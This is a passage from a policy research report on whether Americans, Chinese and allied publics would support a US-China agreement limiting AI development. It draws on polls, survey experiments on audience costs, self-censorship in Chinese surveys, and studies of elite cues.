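None of the questions in the table is about an AI treaty between the United States and China. Those that mention a sacrifice are about whether America should accept it alone. Quinnipiac asked what AI companies "in the U.S." should do, and Change Research and Politico asked about situations in which China might pull ahead while America holds back.

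A few other questions come closer. In the AI Policy Institute's 2026 survey, 55% supported coordinating with allies on AI standards and 26% were opposed, but allies are easier to trust than rivals. In its 2024 poll, 50% wanted the United States to use its AI advantage to stop any country from building a powerful system, by enforcing safety restrictions and testing, and 23% wanted it to build powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China. The first option would limit every country, but through American pressure rather than agreement. The University of Maryland's popular treaty proposals did set limits by agreement, but they didn't specify whether China would join.

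Treating support for slowing alone as the minimum level of support for slowing together assumes that people trust China to keep an agreement. If they do, those who would accept limits on American AI while China races ahead should be even happier to accept them when China has to slow down too. But 74% of respondents in the America's New Majority Project survey, from 2024 or earlier, did not trust China to keep an agreement.

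Suppose that 45 of 100 voters would accept an American slowdown whatever China did, 40 would oppose it because China would get ahead, and 15 would oppose it for other reasons, such as a dislike of regulation. If everybody trusted China, an agreement binding both countries could win over all of the 40 and have 85 supporters. If 74% of the 40 expect China to cheat, about 30 will still be opposed, and the agreement will have 55 supporters. Inspections that reassured half of the 30 would raise the total to 70. All of these numbers except the 74% are invented. People who worry about China getting ahead are probably more distrustful than average, so an agreement without inspections might have fewer than 55 supporters.

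Some of the original 45 might also drop out, because they would be happy for Congress to regulate American companies but might object to a president signing anything with Xi Jinping, or to foreign inspectors in American data centres. Leaving a treaty is also slower and more public than repealing a domestic rule.

A pollster could measure the size of these groups cheaply by splitting a sample in half. The pollster would ask one half whether the United States should slow down even if China does not, and the other half whether the United States and China should both slow down under inspection. Both questions would need to name China, because people seem to answer differently when they have China in mind.

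### Research, chips and economic deals

Americans view cooperation much less favourably when it means handing over technology. In YouGov's survey, 10% thought that American companies should share AI research with Chinese companies, 53% thought they should not, and 36% weren't sure. Respondents were more open to sharing medical research, which 39% thought companies should do, and more people wanted a closer relationship with China (35%) than a more distant one (15%).

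The question about AI research doesn't specify what kind. Most people probably pictured work that improves AI products, and few would have thought of the methods the two governments plan to exchange, which are for checking whether a model is dangerous. But an opponent could truthfully call the exchange sharing AI research with China, so a president would do better to describe it as safety testing from the start.

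Americans also dislike chip sales to China. American Compass told respondents that the United States was far ahead of China in AI chips, gave them an argument for selling the chips and an argument against, and asked them to choose. It then offered everyone a compromise of selling only chips a year or two behind the best. After that, 58% wanted to ban all sales, 33% wanted to sell only the less advanced chips and 9% would sell the most advanced ones. Among Republicans, 67% supported a total ban, compared with 50% of Democrats.

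American Compass campaigns for this ban, and its description of America as far ahead in the chip market makes a ban sound safer. But other pollsters have found similar opposition to technology transfers. The AI Policy Institute, which has different aims, found that 72% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats supported controls on AI software and hardware exports to adversaries. YouGov's question on research gave respondents no arguments.

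In the same American Compass survey, respondents were much more supportive of an economic deal. With Trump about to meet Xi in Beijing, 66% wanted him to try for a deal that would increase economic cooperation, 12% wanted him to take a hard line that would further separate the two economies, and 22% weren't sure. The group American Compass identified as the strongest China hawks, 39% of the sample, saw China as a rival or adversary and opposed both Chinese investment in the United States and chip exports. Even they preferred a deal to a hard line, by 55% to 24%.

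Respondents probably favoured the deal because the question gave no terms. They didn't have to accept a Chinese factory or a shipment of chips, and a deal sounds better than a quarrel. *Americans Want to Outperform China, Not Fight It* (Sagatelova and Guha, 2026) similarly reported that 69% of registered voters in a poll by Third Way, a centre-left think tank that advises Democrats, wanted the government to work with China where the two countries' interests align, instead of trying to stop China at every turn. There is little reason to oppose cooperation where interests align, and the disagreement is over where they do. The Star's *US-China cooperation backed by most Americans, new national survey reveals* (2026) described relatively broad support for cooperation on diplomatic issues in a June 2025 poll by the Committee of 100, a Chinese American civic group, but that question was just as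 general.

A president could therefore be popular on the day of a summit and less popular once people read the terms. The risk is greatest with Sebastian Mallaby's bargain, which would trade looser export controls for a safety pact. Most people like the idea of a deal, but a majority of voters in the American Compass poll opposed selling even older chips.

Voters can oppose chip sales to China and still want limits on AI. American Compass asked people who opposed at least some chip exports which argument they found most convincing. The most popular was that AI is dangerous, especially in the hands of an authoritarian government, and that the United States should do everything it can to keep the technology from China. A voter who believes this might well support a pact that limits AI, as long as it did not include chip sales.

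Cyber-attacks may be an easier subject for cooperation. They were among voters' main worries about China in the Third Way poll, and participants in Third Way's focus groups talked about power grids, banks and traffic lights. An incident channel could help with attacks by criminals or by AI agents that neither government controls, but it would do little to reassure voters who think the attacks come from Beijing.

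### Sponsors and "not sure" answers

Many of these polls come from organisations that want a particular answer. AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* (2026) describes the institute's work as educating policymakers and the public about the urgent need for oversight of AI, and the institute has a sister organisation that builds support for legislation. A sponsor can get a favourable result without falsifying anything if it pairs its preferred option with an unappealing alternative, asks about the policies it expects to do well, and puts the best figure in the headline.

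A sponsor's result is more believable when a pollster with no stake in the answer finds something similar. Independent polling strongly backs the finding that Americans support AI safety standards. Quinnipiac found 86% in favour, even with a warning about slower development, while the AI Policy Institute found 59% to 78% support across eight questions on federal oversight. Results that a sponsor would not have wanted are also more believable. The Future of Life Institute had little reason to want 60% of people to call international competition a good reason to build advanced AI, and American Compass gains little from its finding that most China hawks want an economic deal.

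Polls disagree about which age group worries most about AI, and it is hard to check whether differences between their samples are the reason. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 73% of voters aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited, compared with 41% of those under 35. The NORC poll reported by Ortutay and Sanders found more concern among people under 30 than among those aged 60 or over. The institute recruited likely voters from panels that people volunteer to join online, while NORC selects its panel at random from the whole adult population. The institute also asked about excitement and concern, while NORC asked about speed. Either difference could explain the conflicting results. The disagreement matters politically because Pew found that older people, who vote at higher rates, care most about American leadership in AI. If the institute is right, they are also the most worried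 about the technology and may be open to an agreement. If NORC is right, an agreement would appeal most to young people, who vote less.

Many people have no opinion, but how many a poll records depends on whether it offers a "not sure" option. American Compass's chip question didn't, so everybody had to pick a policy. YouGov's question about AI research did, and 36% chose it. Leaving those people out would raise opposition from 53% to 84%, and making them choose could have put it anywhere from 53% to 89%. In the same YouGov survey, 41% had no opinion of Xi, and 47% didn't know whether trade between the United States and China was fair.

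A president can't count the undecided as supporters, because they are the most likely to form a view after the agreement is signed, based on whatever they hear about it first.

### How much AI weighs in a vote

Few voters would treat an AI agreement as their top issue on election day. In July, Emerson College Polling asked 1,100 likely voters for their top issue (*Opposition to data centers growing*, 2026), and 28% chose threats to democracy, 27% the economy, 16% immigration and 13% healthcare. That left 16% for everything else, including AI and foreign policy. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked registered voters the same month to name issues in their own words, 29% named something to do with the economy and 4% named foreign policy.

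Priorities can change quickly, though. In Emerson's June poll, 38% had chosen the economy and 18% threats to democracy, so both moved by ten points or more in a month. The AI Policy Institute found that 74% of voters expected AI to become a more important political issue. A halt in training large models could also affect votes through the economy, if people blamed the agreement for falling share prices or job cuts at AI companies.

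Neither party has much of an advantage on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% of adults trusted the Democrats to do a better job on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans and 39% trusted neither. Only about half of each party's supporters preferred their own party on the issue. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked Americans whether Kamala Harris would have handled various issues better than Trump, 24% said she would have handled AI regulation about the same, the highest share giving that answer for any issue tested.

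Trump's rating on AI was already low in the AP-NORC poll, with 31% approving and 67% disapproving. Interviews began on the second day of Xi's state visit in September, too early to measure reactions to the commitments made during the visit. Some of those who disapproved wanted more regulation. Stephanie Stewart, a teacher in Utah, complained to the Associated Press that the government was letting AI companies do whatever they wanted. She also didn't see why competition with China should stop America from being more humane about AI.

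Most of the approval that Trump could lose is among Republicans, who have conflicting views on AI. In Pew's survey, 54% of them called American leadership in AI extremely or very important, but in the AP-NORC poll, 54% thought AI was developing too fast.

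## Public opinion in China and among US allies

An AI agreement also needs a Chinese leader who is willing to sign it. Xi Jinping doesn't have to win a contested election, but accepting limits on AI could still be risky for him at home. Chinese people think less of their government when it breaks its word, and the government watches closely for signs of their anger. Leaders of American allies do have to answer to voters, who may be asked to accept an agreement that Washington and Beijing negotiated without them.

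### How a public without elections can hurt its leaders

In 2013 Xi told the Communist Party's Central Committee that winning or losing public support was a matter of the party's survival or extinction. The party fears protest, and even a crowd that gathers to denounce Japan or the United States can turn on its own government for being too soft. Police who break up the crowd may seem to be taking the foreigners' side. Weiss (2013), in *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China*, argues that because such protests are politically damaging to stop and risky to allow, a government that lets one continue shows foreign governments that compromise could hurt it at home.

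Online criticism matters partly because it can lead to protest. Angry posts show people how many others feel the same way, and can spread the time and place of a demonstration. *Public Opinion, International Reputation, and Audience Cost in an Authoritarian Regime* (Li and Chen, 2018) cites 2013 research that found Chinese censors tolerated much criticism, even of the country's leaders, but not posts that could bring people onto the streets. Nationalist anger can also do economic damage. *Harnessing the Masses*, a dissertation on Chinese nationalism, found that such anger reduced imports and investment from Japan during the 2012 dispute over the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan calls the Senkakus.

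Only the party elite can remove a Chinese leader. By one count from the 1990s, they numbered fewer than 500, including Central Committee members, retired elders and top military leaders. Nobody can poll them, but an unpopular deal with the United States would give any rival among them an argument against the leader.

The government also has a reason to exaggerate this pressure. According to Asia Society's *Future Crises in the Indo-Pacific*, Beijing often says that popular nationalism limits its room for compromise, even though it has extensive means of controlling public opinion. An American negotiator who hears this during talks on AI would struggle to tell a real constraint from a bargaining tactic. Experiments help because researchers question Chinese citizens rather than relying on officials' claims about public opinion.

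### Broken threats and broken promises in China

In 2014 Li and Chen gave 3,261 Chinese adults the story that Tomz had used in the United States, in which one country invades another. In their version, the Chinese government either stayed out from the start or got involved and then backed down. The table shows how much backing down raised disapproval compared with staying out.

| What the government did before backing down | China, 2014 | United States, Tomz's survey |
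|---|---|---|
| Threatened to use force | 12 points | 16 points |
| Made a show of force | 7.5 points | 16 points |
| Used force without losing any troops | 7 points | 23 points |
| Used force and lost troops | 13 points | 32 points |

Chinese respondents punished an empty threat almost as much as Americans did. In the United States, the penalty doubled if American troops had died before the president backed down, but in China it hardly changed. The Chinese penalty looked smaller when the government had moved or used its forces without losing any troops, which Li and Chen interpret as a reward for a show of force. They may be right, but each Chinese group had only about 650 people, so differences of around five points between scenarios could be due to chance.

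The participants came from an online panel and were younger, better educated and more urban than the country as a whole. The direction in which this skewed the results is unclear, because the penalty was larger among people with degrees (10 points) than among those without (4 points), but smaller among people under 30 (5 points) than among those aged 30 and over (14 points).

A third survey by Li and Chen, in May 2015, is closer to an AI agreement because it was about a promise to cooperate. Li and Chen told 2,114 people that the United Nations was sending peacekeepers to a war zone. In different versions, China stayed out, promised troops and sent them, promised troops and sent none, or sent troops and withdrew them halfway through. The mission failed in every version.

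Disapproval was the same whether China stayed out or sent the troops it had promised. It was 7 points higher if China promised troops and never sent them, and 10 points higher if China withdrew them early. About 62% of those who explained their disapproval of these broken promises mentioned China's reputation and credibility. On this evidence, a Chinese leader would lose little support by joining an international agreement and sticking to it, even if the agreement achieved nothing, but would lose some by joining and then leaving. However, the United Nations is not a rival, and the scenario didn't require China to give anything to one.

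Li and Chen also asked what people would do about a foreign policy they disliked, and the answers depended heavily on how they asked. In the first survey, 52% of those who disapproved said they would forward posts about it online, 23% would write their own and 24% would do nothing. They chose from a short list that suggested posting. In the 2015 survey, people answered in their own words, and 40% said there was nothing they could do. Another 17% would complain on social media, 11% would complain to the government and 2% would protest. Even the 2% may overstate the risk of street protests, because the Chinese phrase that Li and Chen quote means lodging a protest, which someone could do by letter.

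The elite may react differently from everyone else. Backing down raised disapproval less among party members (6 points) than among other people (11 points). But half of the members with degrees, the group most like the elite, said they would express their disapproval in some way, compared with 40% of people who had no degree and were not party members. Many of these members would have used official channels, where a leader is more likely to hear them.

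### Excuses, bluster and American pressure

A Chinese leader who accepted limits on AI would have to explain why. Quek and Johnston (2017), in *Can China Back Down?*, tested explanations in a 2015 survey experiment about a hypothetical conflict between China and Japan. They took approval of a leader who simply made concessions as their baseline, and then measured how it changed when the leader conceded in one of these ways:

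- promising economic sanctions instead of force
- describing China as a peaceful nation
- pointing to what a conflict would cost China's development
- accepting mediation by the United Nations
- backing down in the face of American military threats

Quek and Johnston report that the first four raised approval above the baseline. The fifth lowered it, especially among nationalists and hawks. The baseline was a concession that nobody explained, so the results show that a good explanation helps a leader, but not that it removes the whole penalty for conceding.

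Three of the successful explanations would suit an AI agreement. Xi could present limits as the choice of a peaceful country, as protection for China's economy, or as the result of a United Nations process. He would have more trouble if Washington had just threatened him. An American president who wants to look tough at home might boast of having forced China to accept limits, which could make it harder for Xi to keep to them.

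Economic pressure affects public opinion in more complicated ways than military threats do. For *External coercion and public support*, Yue (2025) surveyed Chinese citizens twice during the 2018 trade war. Respondents were more supportive of standing firm when they thought it had improved China's reputation for resolve, and less supportive when they expected it to hurt the economy. Expected losses influenced their views more as the trade war went on. Tighter American chip controls might therefore anger the Chinese public at first and make it more willing to compromise later, though most people would notice the effects less than higher food prices or factory job losses.

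*Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (2019), by Jessica Chen Weiss and Allan Dafoe, looks at what leaders say before they back down. Weiss and Dafoe ran two experiments in China about territorial and maritime disputes, one with a hypothetical scenario and one that reminded people of recent events. People disapproved more of inaction if the government had explicitly threatened to use force. But bluster, meaning vague threats that came to nothing, raised approval, whereas in the American experiments vague threats only did less harm than specific ones.

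Restraint was also more popular when the government said it would lead to future success, or when it recalled past injustices by foreign powers. A Chinese leader could therefore talk tough about American technology policy and still sign an agreement, by saying that China is biding its time. This makes fierce statements from Beijing, such as a vow never to be bullied over technology, weak evidence that it will refuse a deal. A specific commitment, such as never letting foreigners inspect China's data centres, would be stronger evidence because it would limit what Xi could sign.

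### How Chinese people see AI

People in China are much more enthusiastic about AI than Americans are. In an Edelman survey, 54% of people in China said they embraced greater use of AI, compared with 17% in the United States (Semafor, *China's trust of AI is higher than the US'*, 2025).

People in China worry about some of AI's dangers, but they worry more about the United States. For its *Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2025), Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) asked 2,000 adults online to rate, from 1 to 5, how much each of 17 problems threatened China. Here are six of them.

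| Threat to China | Average score | Rated high or very high |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic competition with the United States | 3.60 | 60% |
| Foreign technology blockades | 3.28 | 44% |
| AI in nuclear, chemical and biological fields | 3.05 | 34% |
| Climate change | 3.01 | 32% |
| Uncontrolled general or superintelligent AI | 2.86 | 30% |
| Nuclear war | 2.66 | 25% |

Uncontrolled AI came thirteenth out of the 17, with 30% of people rating the danger highly, compared with 44% for foreign restrictions on technology. A Chinese leader would therefore appeal to a more widespread concern by showing that an agreement would loosen those restrictions than by arguing that it would reduce the danger of losing control of AI. Sebastian Mallaby has suggested a similar bargain, but loosening the restrictions is the part that Americans like least.

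In April 2024, Corvino and Li (2024, *Survey*) questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking, China's two most prestigious universities. Many of these students will go on to influential jobs. Eighty percent agreed that AI would do more good than harm, and only 17% agreed that it could threaten the human race. Thirty-five percent supported a worldwide pause of at least six months in developing large AI systems, while 43% opposed it. But 85% wanted the Chinese government to regulate AI, and 61% disagreed that AI would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States.

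A separate Chinese survey that Corvino and Li cite found a similar split. About 27% supported a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then the leading American model, while 91% wanted a mandatory ethics, safety and governance framework for every large model used in public services. The Chinese public therefore seems to support rules but not a pause, at least in surveys from before the 2026 warnings about rogue AI agents. People may also have Chinese rules in mind, since Lundgren and Tallberg found a preference for national rules in China.

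Corvino and Li compare the students' views on cooperation with a 2023 poll by the AI Policy Institute, in which 59% of American voters supported an agreement between the United States and China to ban AI in drone warfare and 20% did not. The questions are too different to show which group favors cooperation more. The students judged whether cooperation was necessary for safety, and a student can think it necessary without believing that America would keep its side of a deal.

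### How Chinese people see the United States

Few Chinese people consider the United States a friend, but most want their government to pursue at least some cooperation with it. The best evidence comes from 1,002 telephone interviews conducted from April to June 2025 for the Chicago Council on Global Affairs and the Carter Center. *Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States* (Kafura, Smeltz and colleagues) reports that only 17% of respondents considered the United States a friend of China. When offered three policies towards the United States, 23% chose friendly cooperation, 15% chose actively limiting American power, and 61% chose a mixture of the two as appropriate.

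The American and Chinese governments happened to announce a trade truce on May 12, in the middle of the interviews. The share of respondents who wanted friendly cooperation rose from 18% before the announcement to 28% after it, and the share who saw America as a friend rose from 13% to 20%. With a sample this size, a rise of about six or seven points could be due to chance, so the first change is fairly convincing and the second only just. People who answered the phone in June may also have differed from those who answered in April. Still, this is a rare measurement of Chinese opinion immediately before and after a real agreement with the United States, and opinion moved towards cooperation, with no sign of a backlash.

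Opinion can move the other way just as quickly. In a Carter Center and Emory University survey of 2,506 adults between October 2025 and January 2026, 73% saw the United States as a threat to China's national security, up from 61% in a smaller pilot in summer 2025. Yet 71% thought the two countries had common interests in global security and 68% in technological innovation, according to the Carter Center's *Threat and Opportunity*. Only 29% saw common interests in education, which diplomats usually treat as the easy subject. Gueorguiev, in *Understanding Hawkishness in Chinese Public Opinion*, likewise warns against equating dislike of a country with hawkishness towards it.

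The Chinese public could care more about the terms of an agreement than about whether there is one. The same survey found that people expect the United States to treat China as an equal in trade, and the Carter Center's *Chinese Public Expects to be Treated as Equals in Trade* describes a public ready to make sacrifices for a balanced deal. If people feel the same way about AI, it would be hard to win public support in China for a limit that froze both countries at their current levels, since it could look like a promise to stay in second place. A limit on the size of future models, or on particular military uses, would at least apply equally to both countries.

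Each public may also misread the other. In 2026 the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Say US Tariffs on China Have Been Bad for Both Nations* reported that 78% of Americans thought China wanted to dominate the world. In the 2025 survey, 41% of Chinese people said China should be the dominant leader, and 48% said it should share leadership. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because Americans were probably thinking of China's government, which may have greater ambitions than its people.

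### Self-censorship in Chinese surveys

All of these results depend on people saying what they think. In an authoritarian country, some will give the answer they consider safe, and others will refuse to take part. Corvino and Li point out that their students had to supply a WeChat ID to get paid, and that answers to the two most political questions, on regulation and on cooperation with America, matched the government's position. The 61% figure for students who thought cooperation necessary may therefore be too high. The answers about a pause are easier to believe because the government's preferred answer was less obvious.

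Political scientists use a method called a list experiment to estimate how many people are hiding their opinions. Suppose a researcher shows half the sample four harmless statements, such as "I follow the news every day", and asks how many are true, but not which ones. The other half sees the same four statements plus "I trust the government to negotiate with the United States over AI". Nobody has to reveal their answer to the sensitive statement. If the first group averages 2.1 true statements and the second 2.7, the difference of 0.6 means that about 60% of people trust the government on this. If 80% say they do when asked directly, about 20% of the sample was giving the safe answer.

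The method has drawbacks. Anyone who says all five statements are true reveals their answer to the sensitive one, so researchers have to include some harmless statements that hardly anyone would agree with. Answers to the harmless statements also add noise. With 2,000 people and typical answers, the estimate of 60% would have a margin of error of about nine points, compared with about two for the direct question. The method also gives only an overall share, so researchers can't tell which people hid their views.

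The Chicago Council, Carter Center and Tsinghua surveys asked their questions directly, so we don't know how much to subtract from their results to correct for dishonest answers. Kafura and colleagues note that other organisations have found similar patterns. This is more reassuring about how respondents were chosen than about whether they answered honestly, since people who are afraid of one pollster will probably be afraid of another.

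Self-censorship distorts the experiments less, because it affects both groups that researchers compare. If one in five people who disapprove of the government hid it, whichever story they read, a true penalty of 15 points would show up as 12, which is what Li and Chen found for an empty threat. If people become more careful when the government looks worse, the true penalty could be larger still. The measured Chinese penalties are therefore more likely to be too small than too large. Self-censorship was also far from total, as 41% of participants in the 2014 surveys said they disapproved of what the government had done.

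Chinese opinion after the May 12 trade truce is harder to interpret. People may have warmed to the United States, or they may have decided that it was now safe to speak well of it. The difference matters less to Xi than to researchers, because a deal with the United States carries little public risk for him if people only say what the government allows, and the deal was popular if they meant what they said.

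CISS tested how easily opinion shifts by showing some people news reports before asking them to rate the United States out of 100. People who read no reports gave it 41, those who read positive reports 48, and those who read negative reports 35. Oddly, those who read neutral reports gave the highest rating, 50. A government that directs the news has some power to prepare the public for an agreement, but *Harnessing the Masses* cautions against exaggerating this power, because people weigh the downsides of a conflict for themselves.

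### What allied publics think about AI and the two powers

Politico's *People around the world see a winner on AI* (Dahlkamp, 2026) reports a survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries by Public First, a British polling firm. People in 11 of the countries, including Britain, France and Canada, saw China as the leader in AI. In Germany, only 23% named the United States. Majorities in Japan, India and Vietnam, and just over half of Americans, saw the United States as the dominant AI power.

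These figures depend on wording. Just over half of Americans named their own country in this survey, but only 12% did in Pew's, which let them answer that the two countries were about equal. The word "dominant" may have made people think of rich companies and famous products instead of the quality of the technology. But wording can't explain the difference between Japan and Germany if respondents in both countries answered the same question. That difference matters politically because Germans who believe that China leads will see little point in an AI agreement that excludes China, while Japanese voters who believe that America leads might prefer to keep it ahead.

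Opinion of China has also improved a little, according to Pew Research Center's *International Views of China Turn Slightly More Positive* (2025). Across the 25 countries Pew surveyed in spring 2025, people were on balance more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life.

The nine-country survey of January 2026 allows a comparison of allied, American and Chinese opinion on military AI. In each of China, Taiwan, the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Spain and Finland, 1,000 people rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). The uses ranged from finding safe evacuation routes to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention.

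*Beyond Killer Robots* reports that this last use was the least popular of the six in every country. Even so, Britain was the only country where its average score (3.89) was below 4, the middle of the scale. People everywhere preferred uses that don't kill anyone, by a wide margin in Europe and a smaller one in China and Taiwan. Only about 5% of the variation in overall support was between countries, and the rest was between people in the same country.

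The understanding Scott Bessent described in November, that humans should be involved in military decisions, therefore fits public opinion in China, America and Europe about equally well. A wider ban on military AI would not, because most uses were fairly popular. But the survey didn't ask about agreements, and someone can think it appropriate for their own army to use a weapon and still want a treaty banning it for everyone. People with more confidence in international rules were, if anything, slightly more supportive of military AI, which surprised the researchers. Allied leaders therefore can't assume that voters who like the United Nations will want to give up military AI.

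### Whether allied leaders face the same risk

A British or Japanese prime minister who joined an AI agreement with China could face the same three objections as an American president: that dealing with China is wrong, that the agreement breaks a promise, or that China will cheat. Li and Chen cite studies, including one on the British public, that found audience costs outside the United States, so allied voters also seem to dislike leaders who go back on their word.

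Allied leaders are less likely to break a promise by accepting limits on AI, because few of them can promise to win a race between America and China. Limits on the largest models would also mainly affect American and Chinese companies. In American polls, the argument that reduced support for limits the most was that the country would lose its lead, which hardly applies to countries that aren't ahead.

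Voters in some allied countries also seem more open to international rules. Lundgren and Tallberg's British and German participants preferred them to national rules, unlike the Americans. Britain has already sponsored an AI agreement that includes China, the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, but it set no binding limits, so voters had little to object to.

Unlike an American president, allied leaders risk seeming to take orders from Washington, whether they join an agreement or refuse to. If Trump and Xi agreed on limits and then asked other countries to apply them, a British prime minister who signed might look like a junior partner in their deal. If Trump opposed an agreement that Europe and China both wanted, a prime minister who refused to join could also be accused of obeying Washington. Voters in Taiwan, and probably in Japan and South Korea, might worry less about national pride than about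 what America had offered China in return for an agreement, such as weaker support for their defence.

In the nine-country survey, Britons who trusted the United States more were more supportive of military AI, but support rose by only about a quarter of a point on the seven-point scale between the lowest and highest levels of trust. In Germany, Italy, Spain and Finland, people who distrusted Russia more were more supportive. Trust in China had no clear relationship with support in any country. These are only correlations, and they concern weapons rather than agreements, but they suggest that a European leader defending limits on military AI would face more objections about Russia than about China.

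Who proposes an agreement could matter more to allied leaders than who else has signed it. Gallego and colleagues found that the people they surveyed, including those in Britain, Germany and Japan, preferred the United Nations to lead. An allied government could therefore ask for a United Nations role before it signs, which would make the agreement look less like an American instruction. Xi has a similar reason to want the United Nations involved, since its mediation was among the explanations that made a concession more acceptable to the Chinese public.

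A pollster could separate the two risks by showing British or Japanese voters four versions of an AI agreement, varying whether China takes part and whether Washington or the United Nations wrote it. If support fell mainly when China took part, allied leaders would face the same political risk as an American president who cooperates with China. If it fell mainly when Washington wrote the agreement, they would do better to help write it than to wait until they are asked to sign.

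## How far politicians and parties shape what voters think

Pollsters have mostly asked Americans about AI treaties that no prominent politician had attacked or defended. Once a president signed one, voters would also hear what their own party's leaders thought of it. Political scientists call this an elite cue, a signal from a politician, party or expert that people use to form opinions. If voters mostly follow such cues, today's polls are a poor guide to how popular an agreement would be.

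### Do voters follow their leaders?

The argument that politicians and parties shape voters' views starts from how little most people know about foreign policy. Copying a trusted politician's position is much quicker than studying a treaty. John Zaller's influential version of this argument, which Adam Berinsky later applied to wars, predicts that well-informed people will support a policy when both parties' leaders do, and that voters will split along party lines when the leaders disagree.

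Guisinger and Saunders (2016), in *Mapping the Boundaries of Elite Cues*, describe Berinsky's June 2006 experiment about a hypothetical American military intervention in South Korea. Telling people about casualties had no clear effect on their support, but telling them where the parties stood did. Democrats turned against the intervention when they heard that Republicans supported it, though hearing that Democrats supported it did not persuade them to do the same. Gabriel Lenz reached a similar conclusion about policy in general in *Follow the Leader?* (2012). Using repeated surveys of the same people, he found that voters more often adopt the positions of a politician they already like than choose a politician for those positions.

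If Berinsky and Lenz are right, a president would lose little support by signing an AI agreement. Supporters who disliked the idea would be more likely to change their minds about AI than about the president, and most people who follow the other party's leaders already disapprove of the president.

Kertzer and Zeitzoff (2017), in *A Bottom-Up Theory of Public Opinion about Foreign Policy*, think this underrates voters. They point to the fighting between Israel and Hamas in July 2014, when leaders of both American parties firmly backed Israel and the Senate passed a unanimous resolution blaming Hamas. In a Gallup poll that month, 65% of Republicans thought Israel's actions were justified. Only 31% of Democrats agreed and 47% called the actions unjustified, so many Democratic voters were evidently not copying Democratic senators.

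The Weatherhead Center's *Elite Cues or Social Cues* describes five experiments that Kertzer and Zeitzoff ran on about 4,500 American adults between 2014 and 2016. Participants read a made-up newspaper article about a foreign policy debate, such as whether to increase America's military presence in Asia in response to China's rise. The researchers randomly varied what the article said about politicians' views, and left politicians out of some versions. They also told some participants that other people taking the survey broadly supported the policy, and others that most opposed it.

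In Kertzer and Zeitzoff's study, people's answers consistently moved toward the views of other participants, while the effect of politicians varied greatly from issue to issue. They conclude that peers influence opinion at least as strongly as political elites do. People's existing outlook, such as how much they believed in using military force, mattered more than either. A published poll can therefore change opinion. News that three-quarters of Americans favour an AI treaty might persuade some of the others to support it, and a campaign that made the treaty look unpopular might reduce that support.

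Trump voters in these experiments cared much less than other people about what party elites in Washington thought. That may no longer apply to the views of Trump, the politician who matters most to them, because he was running against those elites at the time and now leads them.

Presidents can apparently lead opinion on some subjects and not on others. Jentleson (2017), in *Public Opinion and Donald Trump's Foreign Policy*, recalls that Ronald Reagan compared Nicaragua's Contra rebels to America's founding fathers and barely moved the polls. But Alley (2023) divided each party's voters into four groups by how isolationist and how militant they were, and found that cues from their own party changed opinions about military alliances in at least three of the four.

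### Where the parties already disagree

Guisinger and Saunders tried to work out which subjects those are. In 2012 they asked 2,000 Americans about nine foreign policy issues. Everyone read a short description of each issue, and some also read that experts, Democratic experts or Republican experts favoured a particular policy. The three messages differed only in who endorsed the policy. The analysis left out about 250 people who leaned towards neither party.

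Guisinger and Saunders expected people to listen to the message from anyone where the parties' voters already held similar views and few agreed with the experts, but only from their own side where the parties were already far apart. Three of the nine issues show this pattern: whether to leave policy unchanged instead of punishing China for manipulating its currency, whether to shift naval forces towards China, and whether to limit greenhouse gases through a cap-and-trade system.

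| Issue and voters | Agreed with the experts, no message | Change after message from experts | From Democratic experts | From Republican experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese currency, Democrats | 13% | +23 | +16 | +12 |
| Chinese currency, Republicans | 8% | +16 | +18 | +20 |
| Naval shift, Democrats | 38% | +7 | +9 | −1 |
| Naval shift, Republicans | 56% | +9 | −6 | +5 |
| Cap and trade, Democrats | 58% | +1 | 0 | −11 |
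| Cap and trade, Republicans | 18% | 0 | 0 | +11 |

Changes of six points or less could easily be due to chance, and those of seven to nine are borderline. On the currency question, every message persuaded voters in both parties. Without a message, 68% of Republicans wanted to impose tariffs on China, and after hearing from Democratic experts only 44% did. On cap and trade, only the Republican message had any effect. It raised support among Republicans and lowered it by the same amount among Democrats, even though most Democrats had liked the policy to begin with. The other strongly partisan issue was an airstrike on Iran's nuclear programme. Republican experts who opposed the strike cut Republican support for it by 14 points, and no other message had a clear effect.

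Military intervention in Syria fitted the theory less well. Voters in the two parties held similar views and few agreed with the experts, so the theory predicted that all the messages would work, but they moved opinion only slightly. When the researchers repeated the question in late August and early September 2013, when the United States seemed about to bomb Syria, the messages had almost no effect. Guisinger and Saunders suspect that both parties' voters were tired of war after Iraq and Afghanistan. If so, the result partly supports Kertzer and Zeitzoff, because a strong enough outlook can outweigh such messages even where the parties agree.

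The pattern is only suggestive because just two of the issues were strongly partisan, and the messages came from unnamed experts instead of party leaders. It still offers some guidance on AI. Republicans and Democrats gave almost the same support to the University of Maryland's treaty on autonomous weapons in 2025, which makes it more like the currency question than cap and trade. But most people already supported that treaty, so experts could lower support much more than they could raise it. Guisinger and Saunders didn't test an attack on a popular treaty, but they showed that one short message, even from the other party, can shrink a majority view on a technical question by a third.

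*How New Issues Become Polarized*, which surveyed American state legislators and studied laws they had passed, also found broad early support for AI policy in both parties. It lists several things that could divide the parties, including competing definitions of the problem. An agreement with China could divide them by turning a debate about making companies behave safely into one about how to treat a rival.

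### What happened when Trump warmed to China

On China, the parties' voters are much further apart. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs regularly asks Americans whether the United States should pursue friendly cooperation and engagement with China or actively limit the growth of its power. The share choosing cooperation rose from 40% in 2024 to 53% in July 2025 (Chicago Council on Global Affairs, *Americans Reverse Course on US-China Competition*, 2025) and to 57% in July 2026 (Kafura, *As Fears of China Wane, Americans Favor Greater Engagement with Beijing*, 2026).

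Trump imposed high tariffs on Chinese goods in 2025 but has sought warmer relations with Xi since they agreed a trade truce that November, according to Axios' *Americans grow a bit friendlier toward China* (2026). If voters simply copied their leaders, Republicans should have stayed hawkish until the truce and warmed afterwards, and Trump's most devoted supporters should have warmed the most.

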